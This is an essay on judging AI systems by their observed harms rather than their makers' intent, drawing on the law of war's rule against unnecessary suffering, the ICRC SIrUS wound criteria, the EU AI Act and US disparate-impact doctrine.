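# Evaluating AI systems by observed harms in deployment rather than designer intent

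## Background: standards of harm in the law of war and in AI

An effects-based standard judges a technology by the harm it causes or can be expected to cause. An intent-based standard judges it by the purpose its designer, provider or user had. The two often lead to the same verdict, as with a poison sold as a poison, but they differ when a product meant to be useful injures people. The question then is when a government, court or company should restrict the product for its effects, regardless of its makers' intent.

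Few AI developers intend to injure anyone, so under a rule based only on intent, few would be at fault. The alternative is to judge AI systems by observed harm, meaning injury or loss recorded after a system is deployed. This requires records, comparisons and agreed limits, which are incomplete for most uses of AI. For more than 150 years, the law of war has had a rule about the suffering that weapons cause, and lawyers and doctors have spent much of that time trying to work out how to apply it.

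### The rule against unnecessary suffering

In 1863 the Russian army introduced a bullet that exploded on contact with a hard surface. It was meant mainly for blowing up ammunition wagons, according to the Swedish legal database lagen.nu (*St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*). In 1867 the Russians altered the bullet so that it would also explode in soft material such as the human body. Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey (2002) write in *New wars, new weapons?* that the danger to troops led the Tsar to invite other states to an International Military Commission in St Petersburg, which produced the Declaration of 1868.

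The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, publishes the text of the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*. In it, the states reason that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to do this. Weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" go beyond that object, so using them would be contrary to the laws of humanity. A soldier who has been shot is usually out of the fight already, and an explosion inside his body adds pain or death with no further military gain. This argument does not depend on what the bullet's inventor wanted.

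Based on this reasoning, the parties made a narrow promise not to use, in wars among themselves, any projectile under 400 grammes that was explosive or carried inflammable substances. For future inventions, they promised only to seek an understanding "whenever a precise proposition shall be drawn up".

The Declaration therefore contained both a principle about the effects of weapons and a 400-gramme weight threshold for projectiles. Anyone can apply the threshold by weighing a projectile, without examining a wound. The legal scholar Henri Meyrowitz, in *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, says it is commonly acknowledged that the threshold is out of date, while the preamble, which states the principle, has lost none of its value. This suggests that it is hard to write a rule that is both precise and durable.

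Meyrowitz traces the principle from the preamble through a draft declaration of 1874 and the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 35(2) of the Protocol forbids the parties to use weapons or methods of fighting "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The double phrase translates a single French one, *maux superflus*, and Meyrowitz objects that the older English versions lost the idea of needless deaths by mentioning only suffering. He also identifies a lasting difficulty with the rule, which is that "superfluous" means more than is necessary, so a reader has to ask what the injury was necessary for.

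The most quoted definition of unnecessary suffering comes from an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons by the International Court of Justice (1996), the principal court of the United Nations. It described such suffering as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives". On this reading, a terrible wound may be lawful if no less harmful means would have achieved the aim, and a lesser wound may be unlawful if it served no purpose. The court also held that humanitarian law applies to all kinds of weapons, including future ones, so a state cannot claim an exemption because its weapon is new.

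Applying these principles to nuclear weapons divided the judges. The United Kingdom had argued that a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas might cause comparatively few civilian casualties. Other states replied that nobody could confine blast, heat and radiation to lawful targets. The Court found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law's requirements, but thought it lacked a sufficient basis to conclude that every use would breach them. By seven votes to seven, with the President's casting vote, it held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, and it left open the case of a state whose survival was at stake. The protection of civilians and the right of self-defence also influenced the outcome, so the opinion is an imperfect test of the unnecessary-suffering rule. Still, the Court did not derive a complete prohibition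 from general principles, even for a weapon whose effects are extreme and well documented.

States have the same trouble with smaller weapons. The ICRC's *Rule 70. Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury*, a commentary on customary law (the law that binds states through their settled practice), reports that states generally agree the rule exists but disagree about how to tell when a weapon breaks it. Many states weigh the injury against the military advantage, and some also ask whether another means was available. France and Russia told the Court in the nuclear case that the rule bans a weapon only once states have prohibited it by treaty, while most other states applied the rule directly. States have cited weapons ranging from barbed lances and projectiles filled with broken glass to landmines and blinding lasers as causing unnecessary suffering, but the ICRC sees too little consensus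 to call all of them unlawful on that ground.

### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Applying a rule about suffering only after a war would protect few soldiers, so Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a weapons review. Any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

The article prescribes no method, but the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) suggests one. Reviewers should consider the weapon's design together with how troops are expected to use it, though they need not foresee every possible misuse, since almost any weapon can be misused. They should also assess the expected size of the wound, the likely death rate, any disability or disfigurement specific to the design, and whether a reasonably equipped hospital could treat the injury, then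 weigh these medical factors against the weapon's military purpose.

Two of the guide's recommendations have counterparts in civilian technology. First, a state that buys a weapon must conduct its own review and cannot rely on the manufacturer's view that the weapon is lawful. Second, reviewers should reassess a weapon when new evidence of its performance or effects emerges, even after the purchase. The second recommendation comes closest to judging a weapon by observed harm, since the rest of the review procedure relies on prediction.

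Few states are known to review the legality of new weapons, although Sweden set up a review body of legal, military, medical and technical experts in 1974, before the Protocol existed. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reports that over 170 states are bound by Article 36 and cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out reviews. The true figure may be higher, since states tend to conduct reviews in secret. Because of this secrecy, outsiders can rarely check whether a review was rigorous or compare its predictions with what the weapon later did.

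Buchan discusses military AI, to which weapons law applies directly. Some of these systems advise a human commander, for example by proposing targets, while others select and attack targets without further human input. He gives several reasons why a reviewer may struggle to judge either kind in advance. Developers cannot always explain why a system behaves as it does, so good test results may be partly luck. A system trained on incomplete or biased data may act unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. A system that keeps learning can change its behaviour after approval, and an adversary can tamper with a system or disguise a school bus as a military vehicle. Reviewers can respond by restricting where and how troops use the system, or by refusing approval.

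There is some disagreement about when autonomous weapons need further review. Australia's defence department plans to keep reviewing them throughout their service. Buchan thinks the treaty requires a fresh review only after a material change to the weapon or to the state's legal obligations. On his reading, a long series of small changes might never require one if no single change was material.

### Deployment, developers, deployers and users

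Article 36 does not apply to most AI systems because they are not weapons. Their makers test them before release and then deploy them, which means they are used by or on people outside the test setting. Harm that a tester predicts and harm that someone observes in deployment are different kinds of evidence. Testers choose the tasks and conditions, while deployment involves far more people, who bring their own purposes, mistakes and vulnerabilities.

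At least three parties can affect the outcome when an AI system is used. The developer builds and trains the system, the deployer puts it into a product or service, and the user operates it or talks to it. For example, a technology company might train a language model, a health insurer might build that model into an advice line, and a customer might ask the advice line about chest pain. If the advice is bad and the customer is harmed, the fault could lie in the training, in the insurer's decision to use a general model for medical questions, or in something the customer left out. One company can hold more than one of these roles, as when a developer runs its own chatbot. A person can also be harmed without holding any of these roles or agreeing to use the system, as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian.

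### The parts of an effects-based standard

A medicine makes a simpler example than either a weapon or an AI system. Suppose a regulator wants to judge a new painkiller by what it does to patients. The regulator needs:

- a list of the harms that matter, such as serious liver injury but not passing nausea;
- a count of those harms among people who took the drug;
- a measure of exposure, the amount of use over which the regulator counts the harm, here one patient taking the drug for one year (a patient-year);
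- a baseline, the rate of harm to compare with, for instance among similar patients on an older painkiller;
- a threshold, the level of harm at which a duty to report, investigate, restrict or withdraw the drug begins;
- a rule of attribution, for establishing whether the drug caused an injury and which party is answerable for it;
- a way of weighing the harm against the drug's benefit.

A count of injuries is hard to interpret without knowing how many people were exposed and for how long. Three hundred liver injuries would be alarming among a thousand patients but perhaps unremarkable among ten million. A rate accounts for this by dividing the count by the exposure. In a hypothetical example, 3 injuries in 20,000 patient-years on a new drug make a rate of 15 per 100,000. If the rate on the older drug is 10 per 100,000, the relative risk (the new drug's rate divided by the older drug's) is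 1.5, so the new drug looks 50% more dangerous.

Three cases are very few, and chance could easily have produced one or six instead. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of values around the estimate. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals calculated would contain the true rate. For 3 injuries in 20,000 patient-years, the interval runs from roughly 3 to 44 per 100,000, so the drug might be safer than the old one or four times as dangerous. If the regulator instead found 300 injuries in 2 million patient-years, the rate would still be 15 per 100,000, but the larger exposure would narrow the interval to about 13 to 17, entirely above the old drug's 10.

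The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from a clean record. If the true rate were 15 injuries per 100,000 patient-years, a study covering 20,000 patient-years would still find no injuries about one time in twenty. A short record without injuries is therefore weak evidence of safety when the harm is rare.

More data will not solve the problem of attribution. At the old drug's rate, the regulator would have expected 200 injuries in 2 million patient-years, but it found 300. If the two groups of patients are alike, the new drug probably caused about 100 of the injuries, but the count does not identify which 100. If doctors gave the new drug mainly to sicker patients, that estimate fails. Even where the drug clearly caused an injury, responsibility may rest with the manufacturer, with a doctor who ignored a warning, or with a patient who took a double dose.

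Statistics can inform a decision about what to do, but they can't settle it. Suppose the new painkiller causes five more liver injuries a year per 100,000 patients but prevents thirty deaths from stomach bleeding. Many regulators would keep it on the market, perhaps with a warning. Someone has to decide how many injuries a prevented death is worth and where the threshold for acting should lie.

### Why compare AI with weapons

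Article 35(2) supplies two of these parts, a kind of harm and, through the Court's interpretation, a weighing of that harm against military aims. It gives no unit of exposure, numerical baseline or threshold. The ICRC's SIrUS Project, begun in 1996 and named after "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", tried to make the phrase measurable with medical criteria. Daoust and colleagues record that the experts who met to discuss its specific proposals in January 2001 did not broadly accept them, and Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, still describes the meaning of the prohibition as unclear. This failure is relevant to AI because the project had advantages that most attempts to measure AI harm lack. It dealt with bodily wounds, which surgeons can examine, and with a rule that states already accepted.

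The analogy between weapons and AI systems has limits. Armies buy weapons to injure people, and the legal test is only whether the injury was more than the military aim required. Most AI systems are not meant to injure anyone, and the people they harm are customers, patients or passers-by whom nobody had a right to injure.

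## Intent, design and effect as grounds for judgment

Someone who wants to restrict a dangerous product can cite its makers' intent, its design or its effects. Judging by design means asking what harm foreseeably follows from how the makers built it, regardless of who uses it.

Intent, design and effect can lead to different judgments of a product such as a portable heater. Its maker wants to keep people warm, so the intent is good. If the heater tips over easily and sets carpets on fire, the design is bad. If the heater is stable but owners start fires by drying clothes on it, the design may be acceptable, but the fire brigade will record the same damage.

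### Design-dependent and use-dependent effects

In *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause “Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering”*, a 1998 account of the SIrUS Project, the Red Cross surgeon Robin Coupland based his argument on the difference between a weapon's design and its use. A design-dependent effect is harm that results from the design, while a use-dependent effect results from how, where or against whom someone uses the weapon.

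A modern rifle bullet's design allows it to deposit up to 2,500 joules of energy in a human body. Who is hurt, how many die and how many of the wounded have injured limbs depend on how the bullet is used, such as whether a soldier fires into a crowd or a sniper aims at people's heads. By contrast, whoever steps on a buried anti-personnel mine loses a foot or a leg, because the makers built it to explode under the pressure of a foot. Only the number and kind of victims depend on where soldiers lay it. The retinal bleeding caused by a blinding laser is also plainly a result of its design.

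Coupland's rule of thumb is that design largely determines the nature of an injury, while use determines how many people are injured and who they are. Either can determine which part of the body is hit. He allowed for exceptions. For example, a mine can be set off by a soldier or a farmer, so its indiscriminate effect can also result from its design.

Weapons reviewers have to consider both the weapon itself and how it is used. The ICRC guide gives poison as an example of a weapon that is unlawful in itself. An accurate weapon, however, remains lawful even if troops unlawfully use it against civilians. A bomb with a very wide blast falls between these cases, since it may be lawful at sea but unlawful in a town. Reviewers can approve such a weapon with conditions and write them into the troops' instructions.

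Coupland drew the distinction between design-dependent and use-dependent harm for weapons, but it is also a useful comparison for software. A language model that invents legal citations will invent them for an honest solicitor and a fraudster alike, so that harm is design-dependent. If a stalker uses the same model to write threatening letters, the harm is mostly use-dependent. Other cases are harder to sort. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The developer's choice of training data made the error possible, and the commander brought it about by using the model in a desert. More of the harm done by AI models than by bullets will have this mixed origin, because a model's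 behaviour varies with its surroundings and instructions, while a bullet's mass and shape are fixed when it leaves the factory.

### How "calculated" entered the law of war

The rule against unnecessary suffering concerns a weapon's nature, but for seventy years its best-known English version seemed to concern the designer's intention. The authoritative French text of the Hague Regulations forbade arms "propres à causer des maux superflus", meaning arms apt to cause superfluous injury. The 1907 English text translated this as arms "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", which suggests that somebody intended the suffering. In 1977, Additional Protocol I replaced "calculated to cause" with "of a nature to cause". Meyrowitz points out that the French wording of 1977, "de nature à", means exactly the same as "propres à", so the rule had never changed in French.

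The mistranslation may be a smaller error than it looks. In older legal English "calculated to" often meant "likely to", as in trademark cases about names "calculated to deceive", so the translators may not have been thinking of intention at all. Meyrowitz also quotes an English version of the 1874 draft that already contains the word. The wording continued to vary after 1977. A 1980 protocol banned booby-traps "designed to cause" superfluous injury, and its 1996 revision covered devices "designed or of a nature to cause" it, so that either ground is enough, as the ICRC's *Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* records.

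The difference mattered in a dispute over the American M-16 rifle. In November 1973 Congressman Donald Fraser asked the Defense Department whether the rifle was lawful. Leonard Niederlehner, the department's acting general counsel, replied in January 1974. He relied on the 1907 English text, found an "element of intent" in the word "calculated", and wrote of suffering that was "intentionally superfluous". In *Weapons Regulation, Military Necessity and Legal Standards* (1974), the lawyer Jordan Paust called this plainly wrong, since only the French text was authoritative.

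If Niederlehner meant what he seemed to mean, an army would break the rule only when someone wanted the excess suffering. Few armies want suffering for its own sake, so almost any weapon with a military purpose would be allowed. Paust also feared that such a demanding test of guilt would make it hard to discipline soldiers. He proposed judging the weapon and the person separately. A weapon's legality "must substantially hinge upon effects", while the guilt of someone who designed, adopted or used it depends on what a reasonable person could have foreseen in the circumstances. He conceded that Niederlehner's letter was unclear, and he did not claim that the M-16 was unlawful, because the department had not finished studying what its bullets did to people.

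The two men also disagreed about the 1899 ban on dum-dum bullets, which expand in the body. Niederlehner argued that the M-16's bullet was lawful because a hard jacket covered it completely. Paust replied that the ban was aimed at an effect, expansion or flattening in the body, and mentioned incomplete jackets only as an example. He thought a very large increase in velocity could produce that effect with a jacketed bullet. Coupland later similarly complained that a manufacturer can get the same large wound by firing a "legal" bullet faster.

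Effects were also hard to compare. Niederlehner had written that the M-16 and the Soviet AK-47 did not cause substantially different wounds. Paust cited Red Cross figures showing that the M-16's bullet left the barrel faster (980 metres per second against 720) but that the AK-47's carried about 23% more energy (roughly 2,100 joules against 1,700). The extra energy might make the AK-47 the crueller rifle, although a bullet can pass through a body and keep much of its energy. Paust accepted that tests might show both rifles delivering about the same amount.

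### The blinding-laser ban

Governments returned to purpose as the test in the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), which bans the use or transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. Armies must take feasible precautions to avoid blinding anyone with other lasers, but the ban does not cover incidental blinding from a legitimate use.

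Louise Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recounts that the Red Cross had proposed a simpler rule, which would have prohibited blinding as a method of warfare and deliberately left out any reference to intention. Several governments would not ban an effect without naming a type of weapon. Armies already used lasers routinely to measure distances and mark targets, and Britain and France worried that a soldier whose range-finder blinded someone might face a war-crimes charge.

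The phrase "specifically designed" came from a policy that the American Defense Department announced three weeks before the conference. The French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", the British preferred "primarily", and the Americans said that one blinding function among several would be enough. The delegations wrote the American meaning into the text at the urging of the Red Cross delegate.

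Two devices then close to sale show the effect of the wording. The Chinese company Norinco was offering a "Portable Laser Disturber", and its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers among the main applications. The stated objective of an American system mounted on the M-16 was to detect and jam optical equipment, though the system could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. The leaflet comes close to proving the case against the Norinco device. The American device is harder to judge, because its makers could say they had designed it to defeat equipment. Doswald-Beck saw the danger in this defence. A laser does not damage binoculars but will blind the person looking through them, and she argued that nobody could call that blindness incidental.

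Coupland objected that governments had again prohibited a technology instead of its foreseeable effect on people. But the narrower wording had the practical advantage that governments accepted it. The United States had opposed any protocol on the subject as late as January 1995, and a few unwilling states could probably have blocked the whole agreement. Doswald-Beck calls the result the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that had not yet been used in battle.

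### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives written statements of purpose a similar role. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A regulator can therefore establish intent by reading these documents, as a lawyer could have done with Norinco's leaflet.

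That description matters because the Act's heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, and many systems enter that category because their provider intends them for a listed use, such as sorting job applications or assessing whether people can repay a loan. This gives providers a reason to describe their products narrowly. The drafters partly addressed the gap between intended and actual use by including "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a busy recruiter using software meant to help decide which applications to read first may well reject everyone below a certain score without reading anything. The provider has to consider that risk even if the manual warns against it.

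This duty to assess misuse is broader than a weapons review, in which the state need only consider a weapon's normal or expected use. But it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and a system's intended purpose often determines whether it is high-risk. General-purpose models fit the scheme badly because they have no single purpose, so the Act has separate rules for them, with extra duties for the most capable.

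The EU AI Act treats intent and effect as alternatives in at least one place. It bans certain manipulative systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, if significant harm follows or is reasonably likely, so good intentions do not exempt a company.

### Discrimination without a motive

American discrimination law has distinguished motive from effect for over fifty years. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group, and it requires no proof of motive. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and courts later extended it to fields such as housing and credit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact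 Liability*.

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma or passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the diploma rule were doing the same jobs well without diplomas. A lower court had found no intention to discriminate. The Supreme Court did not dispute this, but it ruled against the company because Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

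In 1991 Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity, which regulators measure roughly with the four-fifths rule. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. Potomac Law stresses this defence in *Disparate Impact Under Fire*. Because of it, an unequal result does not by itself prove a violation. Even if the defence succeeds, the worker can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less harmful alternative that would serve the same purpose. The structure resembles the International Court of Justice's definition of unnecessary suffering, with business necessity in place of military necessity.

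The doctrine of disparate impact suits automated decisions well. A program that ranks job applicants has no prejudiced motive to uncover, and its developer may never have thought about race. The program may still reject one group more often because it gives weight to postcodes or gaps in employment. Under the doctrine, a rejected applicant can begin a claim by showing that rejection rates differ between groups.

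On April 23, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order intended to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Gaston (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Takes Aim at Disparate-Impact Liability*, quotes the order's claim that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" from differences in outcome alone. This overstates the law, because employers can defend a practice as a business necessity. The order's more serious objection is that employers will consider race and balance their numbers to avoid being sued. New Haven, Connecticut, did something similar when it discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had scored well enough. In 2009 the Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that the city's fear of a disparate-impact claim did not justify discarding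 the results, and that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who had passed.

The order changed enforcement more than it changed the law. According to Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025), it told federal agencies to give such cases low priority and the attorney general to start repealing or amending regulations under Title VI, which covers bodies that receive federal money. The Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025. Only the government had been able to enforce those provisions, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private citizens could not sue under them. L&E Global's *Does Employer Disparate Impact Liability Still Exist?* (2025) cautions that the "maximum degree possible" has limits. A president cannot repeal a statute, and the order left in place the 1991 provision in Title VII, under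 which workers can sue without the government's help. The status of state laws is less certain. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes that the order also told the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides them. The same order may lead to advice for employers on giving people without a college education equal access to jobs, which is similar to what the workers at Duke Power wanted.

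### The argument for judging by effects

The case for applying an effects-based standard to AI rests on four premises:

- people are hurt by what systems do, whatever their makers wanted;
- makers of general-purpose models often intend no particular use;
- intent is hard to prove;
- effects can be measured.

A patient who receives the wrong dose is just as ill whether the programmer was malicious, careless or unlucky. Intent still matters for blame, and it helps predict conduct. Someone who builds a tool to defraud pensioners will repair it if it fails, while someone who built a bad budgeting tool in good faith will probably withdraw it once people complain. Paust's separation of the weapon from the person deals with blame. The point about prediction is correct, but an effects-based standard covers expected harm as well as observed harm, so a regulator can treat a maker's purpose as evidence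 of what will happen next.

Military AI supports the premise about general-purpose models, since many military systems rely on models and tools from civilian research. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that oversight should depend on a system's technical behaviour rather than its developer's intent. They would give extra scrutiny to any system that needs machine learning to function, carries risks specific to AI (such as misidentifying targets), and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice. But their test uses expected behaviour and military role, so it does not show that recorded harm would work as a trigger for scrutiny.

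If an evaluation ignores the developer's purpose, the users' purposes become more important, and it seems unfair to hold a developer responsible for a stranger's crimes. Coupland avoided this difficulty by considering only design-dependent effects. For AI, that would often be too lenient on developers, because they can make some kinds of misuse harder. What counts as a design-dependent effect changes with what a maker could reasonably have built. Before child-resistant caps were invented, a child swallowing a bottle of pills might have been blamed on careless storage. Afterward, a bottle without such a cap began to look badly designed.

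During the laser negotiations, Germany proposed banning orders to use lasers "for the purpose of blinding a person permanently". Some delegations objected that purpose was hard to prove. Others, including the chairman and the Red Cross delegate, replied that criminal law and the law of war already required proof of intent for many offences. They had a point, and AI companies leave plenty of written evidence in training instructions, test reports and internal messages. But a large company has many employees with different aims, and one that knows the law depends on stated purpose will be careful about what it states. Intent is therefore harder to prove against cautious companies than against those that publish their intentions.

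The claim that effects can be measured is the weakest of the four. Counting worked in *Griggs* because diplomas and census figures were easy to find, whereas a person harmed by an AI system may never learn that a system was involved. Effects also depend on luck. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked runs over a child. Another driver is just as negligent but meets no child. Anyone judging by results alone would condemn only the first driver, although both behaved the same way. This is a strong reason not to judge a system by a single injury. It is a weaker objection to using a rate calculated over millions of uses, where good and bad luck tend to even out, but that averaging doesn't help when the harm is rare or the system is new.

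The argument therefore supports using a system's effects to decide whether to restrict it, if someone can measure or credibly predict those effects. It does not show that effects should determine whom to punish.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a fraudster builds a program that telephones elderly people, imitates a grandchild's voice and asks for money, but the imitation is so poor that nobody pays. A standard based only on observed harm would provide no grounds for acting against the program. The EU's ban on manipulative systems might not apply either, despite the fraudster's objective, if significant harm was not reasonably likely. Intent is a better basis for judgment here. The police should stop the fraudster for attempted fraud, and they have good reason to expect a more convincing version soon.

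Suppose the health insurer's advice line mentioned earlier tells some callers with chest pain to wait until morning, and several of them die. No one would be at fault under an intent-based standard, because everyone involved wanted to help. The deaths alone would not settle the matter either, because the line may have sent other callers to hospital in time. Under the reasoning used in disparate-impact cases, the harm is unnecessary if the insurer could avoid most of the deaths and keep most of the benefit by passing every call about chest pain to a nurse. If the insurer sees the figures and changes nothing, it can no longer rely on its good intentions, because it is knowingly accepting those deaths.

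The military systems that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list include two built from Llama, a general language model that Meta lets people download and that others use to write essays or answer customers' questions. The American company Scale AI developed one of them, Defense Llama, for command and targeting work. Chinese researchers built the other, ChatBIT. Meta's terms prohibited military use when they built it, so judged by its stated purpose, Meta did nothing wrong.

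A single total of the harm done by "Llama" would combine harm from homework help with harm from military targeting, so it would be of little use in decisions about either. But treating the uses as wholly separate would also be a mistake, because a flaw in the model, such as a tendency to confuse similar place names, carries over to every product built on it. The flaw comes from the model's design, but its severity depends on the use: it could lose a student a mark or send a missile to the wrong town. A regulator would have to judge each deployment by its own effects and also track faults in the shared model before asking how to divide liability along the supply chain. Meta could correct such a fault in its next release, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

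## How the SIrUS Project turned unnecessary suffering into four medical criteria

Robin Coupland approached the rule against superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering as a surgeon. He had worked in all five of the Red Cross hospitals whose records he later used: two in Pakistan near the Afghan border, and one each in Kabul, on the Thai border with Cambodia and on the Kenyan border with Sudan. Surgeons there spent long hours cutting away damaged muscle and amputating the limbs of people who had stepped on buried mines. By the mid-1990s some governments wanted to ban these mines because they injure both civilians and soldiers. But nobody had proved that mines also broke the older rule Coupland was concerned with, which protects soldiers too.

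Doctors had studied the effects of weapons long before the SIrUS Project. Garibian (2022), in *Pain, medicine and the monitoring of war violence*, traces the science of wound ballistics to the years after the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, when experimenters fired bullets into various materials, including corpses. Coupland instead used the records of thousands of living patients. He described his proposals as a first attempt to apply epidemiology, the study of disease and injury across populations, to the law of weapons.

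### A baseline from hospital records

The records began as an administrative tool. From January 1991, hospital staff filled in a form whenever a wounded patient left or died, so that the ICRC's Medical Division could track its hospitals' work. The form recorded the cause of the injury, the delay before admission, a score for the wound, the number of operations, the blood transfused, the days in hospital and any loss of a leg. The database held 23,767 patients by early 1996 and 26,636 by September 1997, when the project published its report.

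Coupland (1996), in *The Effect of Weapons*, proposed using these records as a baseline. He reasoned that most people accept that armies will fight with guns and shells, and would agree that such weapons already cause enough suffering, if not too much. If doctors measure that suffering, anything beyond it can count as unnecessary. Because the reviewer compares one weapon with others and does not ask about military aims, this approach avoids the difficulty Meyrowitz identified, that nobody can call an injury superfluous without saying what it was necessary for.

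The hospitals could not count people who died before reaching them, so Coupland took those figures from military medical publications. Since the Second World War, between 18% and 22% of casualties had died in the field, and a further 2.5% to 4.5% had died after reaching medical care. He then proposed that a weapon causes unnecessary suffering if it meets any of nine conditions:

- more than 25% of all casualties die in the field;
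- more than 7% of patients die in a hospital with basic equipment;
- more than 10% of those who reach hospital have very large wounds;
- survivors stay in hospital for more than a month on average;
- survivors need more than three operations;
- more than 20% of survivors need a blood transfusion;
- permanent disability is inevitable;
- the weapon mainly targets a specific part of the body or its chemistry;
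- a non-specialist hospital cannot treat the injuries.

The case against buried mines was strong on several of these measures. Survivors who had lost a leg or foot to a mine spent an average of 32.3 days in hospital and needed 4.0 operations, compared with 18.1 days and 2.1 operations for people with bullet wounds. Transfusions were needed by 74.9% of the mine survivors and 16.4% of those with bullet wounds. However, the hospital death rate for patients whose mine injuries led to amputation was 6.4%, below the proposed limit of 7%.

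Coupland published the article in March 1996, a month before governments were due to resume talks on mines. That month the ICRC held a symposium in Montreux, Switzerland, on the medical profession and the effects of weapons, which started the SIrUS Project. A group of specialists in weapons, medicine, law and communications then reworked the proposals. Their report, which Coupland edited, reduced the nine conditions to four criteria and lowered the limit for hospital deaths from 7% to 5%. Mines that cause amputation exceeded the new limit, unlike the old one.

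### How surgeons grade a wound

One of the four criteria depends on the Red Cross wound classification, which Coupland published in 1991 to help surgeons describe injuries quickly. *War Surgery* (Giannou and Baldan, 2009), the ICRC's manual for surgeons, presents a version that the organisation's senior surgeons revised in 2002. The surgeon measures the entry and exit wounds in centimetres, checks whether the cavity has room for two fingers, and looks for broken bones. The surgeon also records any injury to a vital structure, such as a major artery or the lining of the brain, and any metal visible on an X-ray. Scoring takes seconds, and a surgeon without an X-ray machine can still do it.

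The size of the wound, the cavity and the fracture determine the grade:

- **Grade 1:** the entry and exit wounds add up to less than 10 cm, with no cavity and at most a simple fracture.
- **Grade 2:** they add up to less than 10 cm, but there is a cavity or a serious fracture.
- **Grade 3:** they add up to 10 cm or more, with a cavity or a serious fracture.

A bullet causes a grade 2 wound if it shatters the thigh bone and leaves a 1 cm entry hole and a 6 cm exit hole. If the exit hole were 9 cm wide, the wound would be grade 3. When a mine has torn off a leg, the surgeon counts the width of the open stump as the combined width of the entry and exit wounds, and the missing part of the leg as a serious fracture, so a stump 12 cm across is a grade 3 wound.

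The grades are a good guide to how much treatment a limb wound needs. *Using the Red Cross wound classification to predict treatment needs in children* (2020) covers 2,463 children under 15 whom Red Cross hospitals treated for limb injuries between 1988 and 2014. Children with grade 1 wounds had a median of two operations and 15 days in hospital, while those with grade 3 wounds had a median of three operations and 40 days. Blood use rose from 33.9 to 72.2 units per 100 patients. The researchers recommended further study of how closely surgeons agree when grading the same wound, which matters if a legal judgment depends on the grade. Chinese military doctors use the same three grades in their *Expert consensus on the evaluation and diagnosis of combat injuries*.

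The grades are a poor guide to who will die in hospital. Among the children, death rates did not differ significantly between grades. Giannou and Baldan report that among patients with abdominal wounds at the Kabul hospital between 1990 and 1992, 9 of 120 with grade 1 wounds died, 11 of 70 with grade 2, and none of the five with grade 3. Most people with very large abdominal wounds probably die before they reach a surgeon, so the hospital figures include only the few who survive that long.

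### The four criteria and the reasons for them

Coupland and his colleagues considered only design-dependent effects. Under their proposal, a weapon causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering if its design foreseeably leads to any one of four results when someone uses it against people:

1. **Specific harm:** a particular disease, an abnormal physical or mental state, a permanent disability or a disfigurement that is characteristic of the weapon.
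2. **High mortality:** the deaths of more than 25% of casualties in the field, or of more than 5% of those in hospital.
3. **Large wounds:** grade 3 wounds under the Red Cross classification.
4. **No treatment:** effects for which medicine has no well-recognised and proven treatment.

The specific-harm criterion distinguishes weapons that attack a particular bodily function from bullets and shell fragments, which transfer energy to whatever part of the body they hit. The makers of a weapon that causes seizures or psychosis, for example, have used medical knowledge to target a specific function. Ordinary fear does not count, because all weapons cause it and it is neither specific nor abnormal. The experts also moved some of Coupland's earlier concerns about hospital care under this criterion. For instance, a weapon that foreseeably caused bleeding in the gut would require transfusions, and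 a war zone rarely has a safe supply of blood. The report connected the criterion with the Martens clause, part of the law of war since 1899, which appeals to "the dictates of public conscience".

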